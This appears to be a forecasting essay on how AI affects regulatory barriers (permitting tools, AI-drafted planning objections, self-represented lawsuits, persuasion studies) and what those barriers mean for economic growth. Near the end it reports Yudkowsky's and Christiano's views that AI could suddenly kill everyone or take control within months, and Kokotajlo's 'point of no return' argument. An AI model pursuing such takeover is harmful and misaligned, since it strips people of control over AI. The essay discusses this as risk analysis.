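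## Whether AI will weaken the barriers or strengthen them

Complying with rules, enforcing them and disputing them is mostly paperwork, which AI makes cheaper. Applicants, officials and opponents can all use the same tools, so whether AI weakens or strengthens the barriers depends on which steps were slow before.

### Faster paperwork

The makers of two permitting tools have published measurements. PermitAI, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US federal research centre, searches old environmental reviews, sorts public comments and drafts parts of new reviews. Its measurements come from a set of PNNL slides, *PermitAI*. PlanAI, from the University of Liverpool and the Cambridge planning service, summarises public responses to local plans, which set out where developers may build in England. Its measurements come from *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation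 analysis* (2026), a blog post by England's housing ministry (MHCLG).

| Task | Time saved | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting comments on federal reviews | 94% | Answering the comments |
| Searching earlier federal reviews | About 50% | New studies of the site |
| Drafting sections of an impact statement | Up to 15% | Checking the draft |
| Summarising responses to local plans | Nearly 99% in the first trial, about 90% later | Logging responses and revising the plan |

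PlanAI saves time on summarising, which is a small part of the job. Planners in Cambridge spent more than 60 hours logging and summarising 320 submissions, according to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025). Summarising took about 18 of those hours, so doing it instantly would save roughly 30% of the time. Some councils in the later trials also spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting data and rerunning the tool.

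Drafting takes up more of a federal review, but PermitAI saved the least time there. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents wrote sections for 102 cases taken from real impact statements. Experts estimated that this could save one to five hours per subsection. Newer models would probably save more, but a faster federal review doesn't always let construction start sooner. Iowa approved the Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line four months after the federal government did, so a faster federal review would have helped little unless Iowa had also moved faster.

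*NEPA by the Numbers* (Clean Air Task Force, 2026) finds that 91% of federal energy decisions are exempt from the longer environmental reviews. These decisions leave little paperwork for AI to speed up. For larger projects, *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) concludes that most of the cost comes from what agencies and developers do to avoid losing in court. An agency that fears a lawsuit may use AI to write a longer review instead of finishing sooner. The limits on lawsuits in BAAJA, the new permitting law, could therefore save more time than any AI drafting tool.

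AI can do more where officials have little to decide. Since May 2026, three English councils have been testing a Google DeepMind tool that checks applications for home extensions and similar work. The aim is to cut the wait from eight weeks to four, with an officer still making each decision, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). These applications make up about 70% of officers' workload. If the tool halved the work as well as the wait, it would free about a third of their time for larger projects.

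California has completely automated some permit decisions. The company Symbium turned parts of the state's permit rules into software that checks plans for rooftop solar panels, as Chaudhri and colleagues describe. A 2022 state law made this possible by requiring most cities and counties to issue such permits automatically.

### Finding rules to repeal

AI can search a legal code for outdated rules much faster than lawyers can. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a Stanford University tool to find about 500 reports that city law requires officials to write, and proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them.

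Repealing the rules is harder. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, wanted to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. By McLaughlin's count, federal restrictions fell by less than 1% in the administration's first year. An agency usually has to publish a proposed repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. Officials also have little incentive to try, because they get more blame for allowing something harmful than for preventing something useful, as Chaudhri and colleagues point out.

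Better safety evidence could help when a regulator or legislature decides whether to allow a technology. The Swedish mammography trial gives health officials a reason to let one radiologist do the work of two. But Waymo's safety record did not persuade New York or Massachusetts, where the dispute was mostly about jobs.

### Planning objections for £45

Objector, a British service that started in late 2025, scans a planning application for grounds to object and rates the impact of each as high, medium or low. It then produces a letter, a speech for the planning committee and a video to influence councillors, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025). Duck, a property lawyer, gives the price as £45 in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (2026). Duck adds that developers could always pay for consultants while residents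 usually could not, so such services make the contest more equal. Small builders can now save on consultants too.

Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a resident in the Midlands who sent more than 500 emails about one housing scheme, including an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport study. Another objector accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. In it, the objector asked whether there was anything to add, and ChatGPT listed flood risk, heritage and other problems that the objector had not mentioned.

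English planning officers must consider every response, but an argument counts the same whether one person makes it or a thousand do. Extra letters repeating an argument therefore take up officers' time without strengthening the legal case. Elected councillors are more likely to respond to the number of objections, as Duck warns, though that effect may fade as they learn how easy the letters are to produce. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, argues that when submissions become easier to produce, both sides in a planning dispute send more and neither gains, because one side's win is the other's loss.

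Planning is one of many services with this problem. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. In 87% of the cases, people were using AI to write long or legally sophisticated text. The researchers describe the strain so far as moderate and expect governments to cope. They think the quickest responses are fees, limits and identity checks. They can't determine with their method how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed.

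Such defences can themselves create barriers. An Irish office that hears appeals about environmental information stopped accepting them by email in April 2026, partly to discourage long AI-written submissions. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes staff who worried about access for people with poor computer skills, and one who pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into the web form instead.

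There is little evidence yet that established companies use AI to lobby against change. The nearest case is a 2023 British consultation on vaping. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) describes a University of Edinburgh study of its 118,756 responses, 76% of which the health department had identified as fraudulent. Almost all of the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Vape companies had a motive to submit them, but so did shops and users. Most of the fake responses answered multiple-choice questions, which simple software could do without modern AI. Officials removed the fake responses, and Britain banned disposable vapes in 2025.

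### Lawsuits without lawyers

Self-represented plaintiffs filed 11.3% of American federal civil suits before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards, not counting prisoners' petitions. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that their filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted the motions, responses and orders in the first 180 days of such cases and found that the total per court had risen by 158% by 2025.

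Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it to compare against. But Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a sample of complaints and found that the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026, so AI probably caused part of the increase.

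So far, these suits are better evidence that AI crowds the courts than that it blocks projects. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and home foreclosure, with none in complex fields such as patents. Challenges to environmental reviews are also complex, and BAAJA now limits who can bring them. AI has not made weak cases win either. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 61% of the complaints that showed signs of AI drafting were dismissed, compared with 54% of the others. Total federal civil filings rose by only 2.9%, partly because people with lawyers filed fewer suits.

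Other courts may be under more pressure. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive just over 30,000 cases a year and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president considers AI the only reasonable explanation for the increase. Tomlinson and Meers think this claim needs better evidence (*Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, 2026).

### When the number of hearings stays the same

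Faster staff can't shorten a queue if the cases are waiting for someone else. Suppose a planning office receives 40 disputed applications a month, its staff can prepare 50, and the board that votes on them has time for 48. If AI increased applications by 55%, the same rise as in self-represented federal suits, and doubled what staff can prepare, the office would receive 62 applications a month and staff could prepare them all, but the board would still have time for only 48.

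| Situation | Arrivals per month | Staff can prepare | Board can decide | Monthly growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| More applications, same staff output | 62 | 50 | 48 | 14 |
| More applications, double staff output | 62 | 100 | 48 | 14 |
| Same, but staff decide 22 simple cases | 62 | 100 | 48 | 0 |

Doubling the staff's output changes where applications wait, but the backlog grows just as fast. After a year it reaches 168 cases, and a new applicant waits three and a half months for a vote. The backlog stops growing only when the council changes the rules to let staff decide about a third of the cases without a hearing.

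Delays get worse even before the board runs out of time. In the standard model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and vary in length, the average time to a decision is:

1 ÷ (cases the board can decide per month − cases arriving per month)

If the board can decide 48 cases a month and 40 arrive, the delay is an eighth of a month, or about four days. If 46 arrive, the delay is half a month, so 15% more cases make it four times as long. Objections can also slow the board without adding cases. If they make each hearing 30% longer, the board can decide only 37 cases a month, fewer than the original 40.

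The example overstates the growth in the backlog if the extra cases are weak and quick to reject. If the 22 additional applications took half as long to hear, the backlog would grow by the equivalent of 3 ordinary cases a month. A council can also schedule more meetings. Other limits are harder to change. Only Congress can create new federal judgeships, and the Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years. AI will therefore speed up decisions that the law lets staff or software make more than those that a judge, a board or voters must make.

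### What persuasion experiments imply for local politics

Conversations with AI can change people's political opinions. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. It also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' views of a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 707 political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. When they followed up a month later, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

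Shifts of that size could decide a close local vote on a data centre or a zoning plan. But the participants had agreed to talk with an AI about politics, which most residents may not do, and each heard only one side, whereas in a real campaign both sides could use AI. The experiments also measured people's opinions, but a planning board mostly hears from those who come to its meetings. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of meetings on new housing in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and found that about 63% of the speakers opposed the project and 15% supported it.

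Supporters of new housing may gain more from using AI to make letters easier to write than from using it to persuade people. Neighbours who expect to lose light or parking will attend a planning meeting anyway, while someone who might rent one of the new flats has little reason to spend an evening there. An AI tool that finds such people and drafts their comments could make the hearing more balanced. It would help less where future residents live in another city and councillors can ignore them.

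### New opponents, and paying them off

AI could gain opponents faster than supporters if it replaces many workers at once. Drivers have shown how much an organised occupation can do, and some workers also have formal powers. Large German companies have frozen AI projects for months while negotiating with employee councils, according to Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*. Programmers and call-centre staff have no permit process through which to oppose AI, but they can vote. Polls already show that most Americans want stricter rules on AI.

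Larger gains from AI leave more money to compensate the people who lose from it. If replacing a truck driver saves $57,000 a year and the technology costs little, the company could pay the driver half that sum each year for five years and still save money from the first year. Employers made a similar deal with Pacific dockworkers in 1960. Such deals are harder in an industry with many firms, because a new company with no drivers to compensate can undercut those that pay. Workers also have to trust that the payments will continue, and the union loses members even if they do.

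Governments and developers can also pay neighbours to accept construction. The British government has promised people living within 500 metres of new high-voltage pylons up to £250 a year off their electricity bills for ten years. The payments may reduce opposition to power lines, but they won't satisfy someone who values the view at more than £2,500. Developers in Los Angeles could afford much more, given the gap between prices and building costs, but they would first have to settle who counts as a neighbour and whether a payment stops anyone from suing.

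Competition between jurisdictions could weaken the barriers without compensating those who lose out. Utah opened an office in 2024 that can waive rules for AI trials, and Texas has since started a similar programme. Success elsewhere has less effect where the losers are well organised. New York has resisted driverless taxis despite their success in Phoenix. Silicon Continent notes that taxi drivers in Brussels stalled the liberalisation of ride-hailing in 2022 by blocking the city, years after such services had become ordinary elsewhere.

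### The gains from migration that voters refuse

Some optimists expect resistance to collapse once the gains from AI are large enough. They argue that a country might tolerate bad housing rules when they reduce its growth by a fraction of a percent, but not when its neighbours are growing by 20% a year. Yudkowsky disagrees, because rich countries already turn down large gains from freer migration. *Economics and Emigration* (Michael Clemens, 2011) collects estimates suggesting that removing all barriers to migration would raise world output by roughly 50% to 150%, mainly because the same worker produces far more in a rich country than in a poor one.

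Estimates of the gain from freer migration are uncertain, since the largest assume that a very large share of people in poor countries would move. Even a tenth of that gain would be huge, but voters still refuse it. Competition between countries hasn't changed their minds either. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, and few other countries have copied its immigration policy.

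One reply is that most of the gain from migration goes to the migrants, who can't vote in the country they want to enter, whereas AI could give voters themselves cheaper medical care and legal advice. This reply is good for health care but poor for housing, because the people who would move to Los Angeles can't vote there either. Many voters also oppose immigration for cultural reasons, so their opposition may not extend to AI.

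Migrants also need a government's permission to work, while firms can use AI for most office tasks without it. The comparison with migration therefore applies mainly to sectors that require permits or licences. Even in those sectors, people may give more weight to gains they can see in a neighbouring place than to gains that economists have only modelled. Cheap flights within California helped persuade Congress to deregulate airlines, although other Americans had paid higher fares for decades by then.

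### Which side AI will help more

By 2030 AI will probably shorten the wait for routine approvals by a quarter to a half in places that let staff or software decide them. The effect on large, disputed projects will be smaller, most likely a change of no more than six months in either direction. There is about a 50% chance that AI will have made these projects noticeably faster by then and a 25% chance that it will have made them slower. A speed-up is more likely for federal energy projects, because of the new limits on lawsuits, and less likely for local rezoning, where elected councillors decide. Like the other forecasts here, these are judgements. They depend more on whether governments require hearings for fewer decisions than on how good the models become.

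## Putting the estimates together into a forecast

Forecasting growth under a barrier requires three numbers: the sector's share of spending, the elasticity of substitution, and how many years the barrier will last. The first two go directly into the formula for total output. The third determines how much the slow sector has grown by a given date.

### Twenty years of the 35% example

In the ten-year example, 35% of the economy did not grow while the rest grew tenfold. Suppose the rest grows tenfold again in the second decade and the elasticity is 0.5.

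| | Slow part frozen for good | Slow part freed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow part's output after 20 years | Unchanged | 10 times |
| Total output after 10 years | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Total output after 20 years | 2.8 times | 24 times |
| Growth per year, first decade | 9% | 9% |
| Growth per year, second decade | 1.5% | 26% |

The two economies are identical for ten years, so a forecaster couldn't use the first decade's output figures to work out which one to expect. In the second decade, the permanent barrier nearly stops growth because the frozen part already accounts for 84% of spending. If the barrier is removed, both parts grow tenfold, and so does the total.

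A sector might also make up for lost time once restrictions on it are lifted. If the slow part caught up completely by year 20, growth in the second decade would average 45% a year. Telemedicine caught up within weeks once Medicare paid for it, but housing can't catch up that fast because builders need years to add even a few percent to the stock.

### The same sum with the sector estimates

A more realistic version gives each sector its own numbers. The shares below add up to 35%, with health care at 12%, roughly midway between its share of value added and its share of spending. The legal share for housing and construction is the size-weighted average of two thirds for real estate and a quarter for construction. This stretches an estimate about the shortage of homes to cover growth.

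| Sector | Share of spending | Part of the slowness due to law | Years until the law loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and construction | 16.5% | 55% | 15 |
| Energy | 3% | 50% | 3 |
| Transport | 3.5% | 33% | 2 |
| Health care | 12% | 40% | 7 |

Each sector grows by 1% a year until its barriers loosen. Its growth rate then rises by the part of the gap with the rest of the economy's growth rate that was caused by law. If the rest of the economy grows by 6% a year, for example, the gap is 5 percentage points. In health care, law accounts for 40% of the gap, or 2 points, so the sector grows by 3% a year from the eighth year, when its barriers loosen.

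| Growth in the rest of the economy | Legal barriers | Total growth, years 1–10 | Total growth, years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a year | Permanent | 10% | 3% |
| | As estimated | 12% | 11% |
| | None | 19% | 16% |
| 6% a year | Permanent | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| | As estimated | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| | None | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The lower half of the table is more believable. If there were no barriers and the rest of the economy grew by 26% a year, housing and construction would have to grow by almost 15% a year. If the rest of the economy grew by 6%, they would have to grow by less than 4%.

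At 6%, the estimated barriers reduce annual growth by about 0.8 percentage points in the first decade and 0.5 in the second. Housing accounts for around two thirds of the first decade's reduction, because it is the largest of the four sectors and has the longest delay. Energy and transport account for very little of it. The energy result is misleading because the formula treats electricity only as something people buy, but a shortage would also slow data centres and factories.

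### Which input matters most

With the estimated barriers and 6% growth elsewhere, growth is 4.2% a year in the first decade. The next table changes one input at a time from this baseline.

| Input | Range tried | Total growth, years 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the rest of the economy | 3% to 10% | 2.3% to 6.3% |
| Length of the delays | Permanent to none | 3.9% to 5.0% |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.2 to 1 | 3.4% to 4.4% |
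| Size of the four sectors | 45% to 25% | 3.7% to 4.6% |
| Growth while barriers last | 0% to 2% | 3.7% to 4.6% |
| Part of the slowness due to law | None to all | 3.9% to 4.4% |

Varying growth in the rest of the economy across its range changes the forecast by 4 points, and no other input changes it by much more than 1. The ranges are judgements, but growth in the rest of the economy would still have the largest effect if its range were half as wide. That growth depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly offices, shops and factories reorganise around it, which they can mostly do without a permit.

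For total growth to reach 4% a year, the threshold for economic transformation, the rest of the economy has to grow by about 5.7% a year with the estimated legal barriers, compared with 4.7% without them. The barriers have a far larger effect on explosive growth, reducing total growth from 19% to 12% a year when the rest of the economy grows by 26%.

### What published forecasts assume about barriers

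Few published forecasts model legal barriers. The lowest well-known forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists it with eight others. Charles Jones's latest numbers are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. The research group Epoch AI built the simulator *GATE* (2025). The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its newest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

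| Forecast | Latest numbers | Treatment of barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after ten years | No separate barriers; AI affects few tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues | US GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in 2030 | Leaves out politics; workers take time to change jobs |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Range of others' estimates, from about 1% to 45% after ten years | Varies by study |
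| Epoch AI | No single forecast; users choose the settings | Investment takes time; no courts or voters |
| AI Futures Project | 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | Forecasts what AI can do, not GDP |

Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to help with few tasks. He thinks AI does best where success is easy to measure, as in transcribing a recording, and struggles where success depends on context, as in diagnosing a cough. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), he expects AI to affect no more than about 5% of output. Repealing every permit law would barely change his forecast. AI's progress since 2024 has made the 5% limit hard to defend.

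Jones argues in a 2026 essay that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, whether the obstacle is technical or legal. In the joint paper's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, even though the model uses an elasticity of 0.5 and has no robots. Part of that growth comes from office workers who move into jobs that AI does not affect, such as construction, where the model has no caps on new homes to limit output. The 32% figure is therefore too high for a world with today's rules. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

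The Council of Economic Advisers excludes AI that can do everything people can, and still does so in the April version of the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This leaves out the case that matters most for transformation. The highest ten-year estimate, 45%, would add 3.8 percentage points a year to growth.

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The model includes the cost of expanding quickly and can include scarce land, but it leaves out opposition to projects. Its results are therefore best read as what would happen if everyone agreed to the projects. However, in their earlier review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu named the intensity of regulation as one of the main open questions.

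The AI Futures Project comes closest to a growth forecast in *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, GDP growth in the scenario reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, even though the American and Chinese governments deliberately slow AI down. Under the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, if 35% of the economy stood still, total output could never exceed 2.9 times its starting level. Growth of 85% a year would reach that ceiling in under two years, so the scenario needs housing, medicine and energy to be freed to grow almost at once.

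Other forecasters disagree more directly about barriers. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while the OECD expects barely half a point. AI Frontiers attributes the difference largely to disagreement over whether friction such as licensing and liability will slow adoption, as the OECD thinks, or whether investment will overcome it, as Goldman Sachs thinks.

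Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave an average probability of 14% to very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would be as able as highly competent chief executives and robots would work faster and more reliably than people. Even in that case, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year. They evidently think something besides AI's ability will hold output back, but we can't tell from their forecasts how much of that effect comes from law.

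### American productivity in late 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A single quarter is a poor guide, since the first estimate was 3.6% and the 1.3-point revision is larger than most estimates of what AI adds in a year. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the past four quarters. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

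AI probably explains little of the improvement in productivity so far. Economists at the Federal Reserve concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. But the economists finished most of this work in June, so it doesn't cover the stronger models of the autumn. Companies increasingly credit AI for productivity gains when they talk to investors, as the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) notes, but they have a reason to sound up to date.

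AI has had a more visible effect on investment. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, by the first estimate, while spending on information-processing equipment grew at 37.4% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But much of that equipment comes from abroad, and imports don't add to GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. The calculation leaves out construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic.

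Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The two estimates are compatible if Slok's leaves out imports. The Council of Economic Advisers found the same 1.3 points for early 2025. That figure does not rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, although the Council suggested it did. Those forecasts concern productivity gains from AI, and spending on a data centre raises GDP even if its computers turn out to be useless.

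The figures show that AI had not transformed the American economy by the autumn of 2026, but they can't show whether it is about to. Firms often spend heavily on reorganising before they benefit from a new technology, which can lower measured productivity at first. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, says that a temporary boom and a lasting rise in the economy's capacity can look identical in the data for years. The figures also don't separate the effect of legal barriers from other causes. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, but Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

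### Three errors in counting barriers

Forecasters can easily count a barrier twice. The OECD's estimate of about half a point a year already assumes slow adoption, so a forecaster who subtracted another 0.8 points for legal barriers would conclude that AI slows economic growth. Similarly, a late power line that holds up a data centre belongs in either the energy estimate or the AI estimate, but not both.

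Another error is to treat barriers that only cause delay as permanent. In the version with 6% growth elsewhere, assuming permanent barriers instead of the estimated ones changes the forecast by only 0.3 points a year in the first decade, so the error matters little in a short forecast. The difference rises to 1 point a year in the second decade.

Finally, American rules don't bind other countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a loss of 0.8 points in American growth takes about 0.2 points off world growth. Other countries can also make discoveries that Americans later use, such as a drug that passes its early trials in China. But other countries have barriers of their own, as Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops show.

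### Flat GDP does not prove that AI is weak

Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't infer from steady GDP growth that AI can't be very powerful, in an online discussion with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had proposed that AI's effects would count as gradual if world output doubled over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled in a single year.

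Yudkowsky expected the test to fail. In his main scenario, world output grows at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI suddenly kills everyone. Part of his argument was about regulation. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time was spent waiting for officials, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. A company with software good enough for driverless cars would still need permission to put them on the road.

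Christiano argued that a slightly weaker AI will exist before an extremely powerful one, and that it will already transform the economy. Yudkowsky answered that a small technical difference can have enormous effects, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not built spaceships. Christiano's essay had already addressed this example. It argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas companies try to make each version of AI useful, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly.

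The evidence since 2021 is mixed. AI has gone from writing simple text to solving famous open problems in mathematics with hardly any visible effect on GDP, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But he exaggerated the power of regulators over driverless cars, which California and Texas allowed before the technology was ready for wide use. The test remains open. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first.

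Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued more generally in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the "point of no return" could come before economic growth speeds up. This is the point he cares most about, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth speeds up only after companies have built new products, found customers and displaced established rivals. Winning a political or military struggle may take less time, and a government might keep its best AI off the market. Kokotajlo compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not speed up much until about 1850.

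One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up the whole economy might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, which could easily include the dangerous ones. Another objection is that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. He concedes that he has no equally precise substitute, but thinks the stock-market value of the leading AI companies would be a better measure.

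Kokotajlo is right that GDP is a late and noisy measure of what AI can do, but GDP is still what a forecast of output has to predict. Flat GDP is also just as consistent with AI that is less useful than it looks as with strong AI whose effects haven't shown up yet. Direct tests of AI's abilities can separate these two explanations, and by late 2026 they clearly favour strong AI in mathematics and programming.

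### A forecast

American output per person has about a 40% chance of growing by at least 4% a year over some ten-year period that starts before 2036. Without legal and political barriers, the chance would be about 50%. If it happens, the period will most likely start between 2030 and 2034. The chance of explosive growth over the same horizon is about 5%, because the slow sectors would have to be freed from those barriers at nearly the same time as AI improved everything else.

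These are judgements that rest mainly on how fast the rest of the economy might grow. Given the estimated barriers, it would have to grow about 5.7% a year for a decade, more than twice the recent pace of productivity growth. AI that can do most office work makes that possible. The main reason to put the chance below one half is that firms took decades to reorganise around electric motors and computers.

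### Five indicators to watch

| Indicator | Latest figure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | Up 2.4% in the past year | Average above 3.5% a year for three years |
| Number of American homes | Grew 0.64% a year in the 2010s | Above 1.5% a year for three years |
| New high-voltage transmission lines | 322 miles in 2024 | More than 1,700 miles a year by 2030 |
| AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor | A pilot in Utah, with about 1% of Americans | States with a quarter of Americans by 2030 |
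| Data-centre capacity that moratoriums are likely to delay | 2.3 GW, about 6% of the capacity expected in 2027 | More than 10% of a year's expected capacity |

Output per hour deserves the most weight, because growth outside the slow sectors matters most in the calculation. If output per hour grows by an average of more than 3.5% a year for three years, faster than in the surge of the late 1990s, the chance of transformation would rise to about 65%, unless the economy was recovering from a recession. If output per hour is still growing by less than 2.5% a year at the end of 2030, the chance should fall to about 20%.

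The next three indicators measure whether barriers are loosening in housing, energy and health care. They matter more for the second decade than the first, and crossing any one of their thresholds should move the forecast by only a few points. If output per hour passes its threshold while these three don't change, rents and medical bills will probably take a growing share of spending, and growth will be harder to sustain. Crossing the data-centre threshold, by contrast, would mean that opposition had begun to slow AI itself, and therefore the growth of every industry that uses it.
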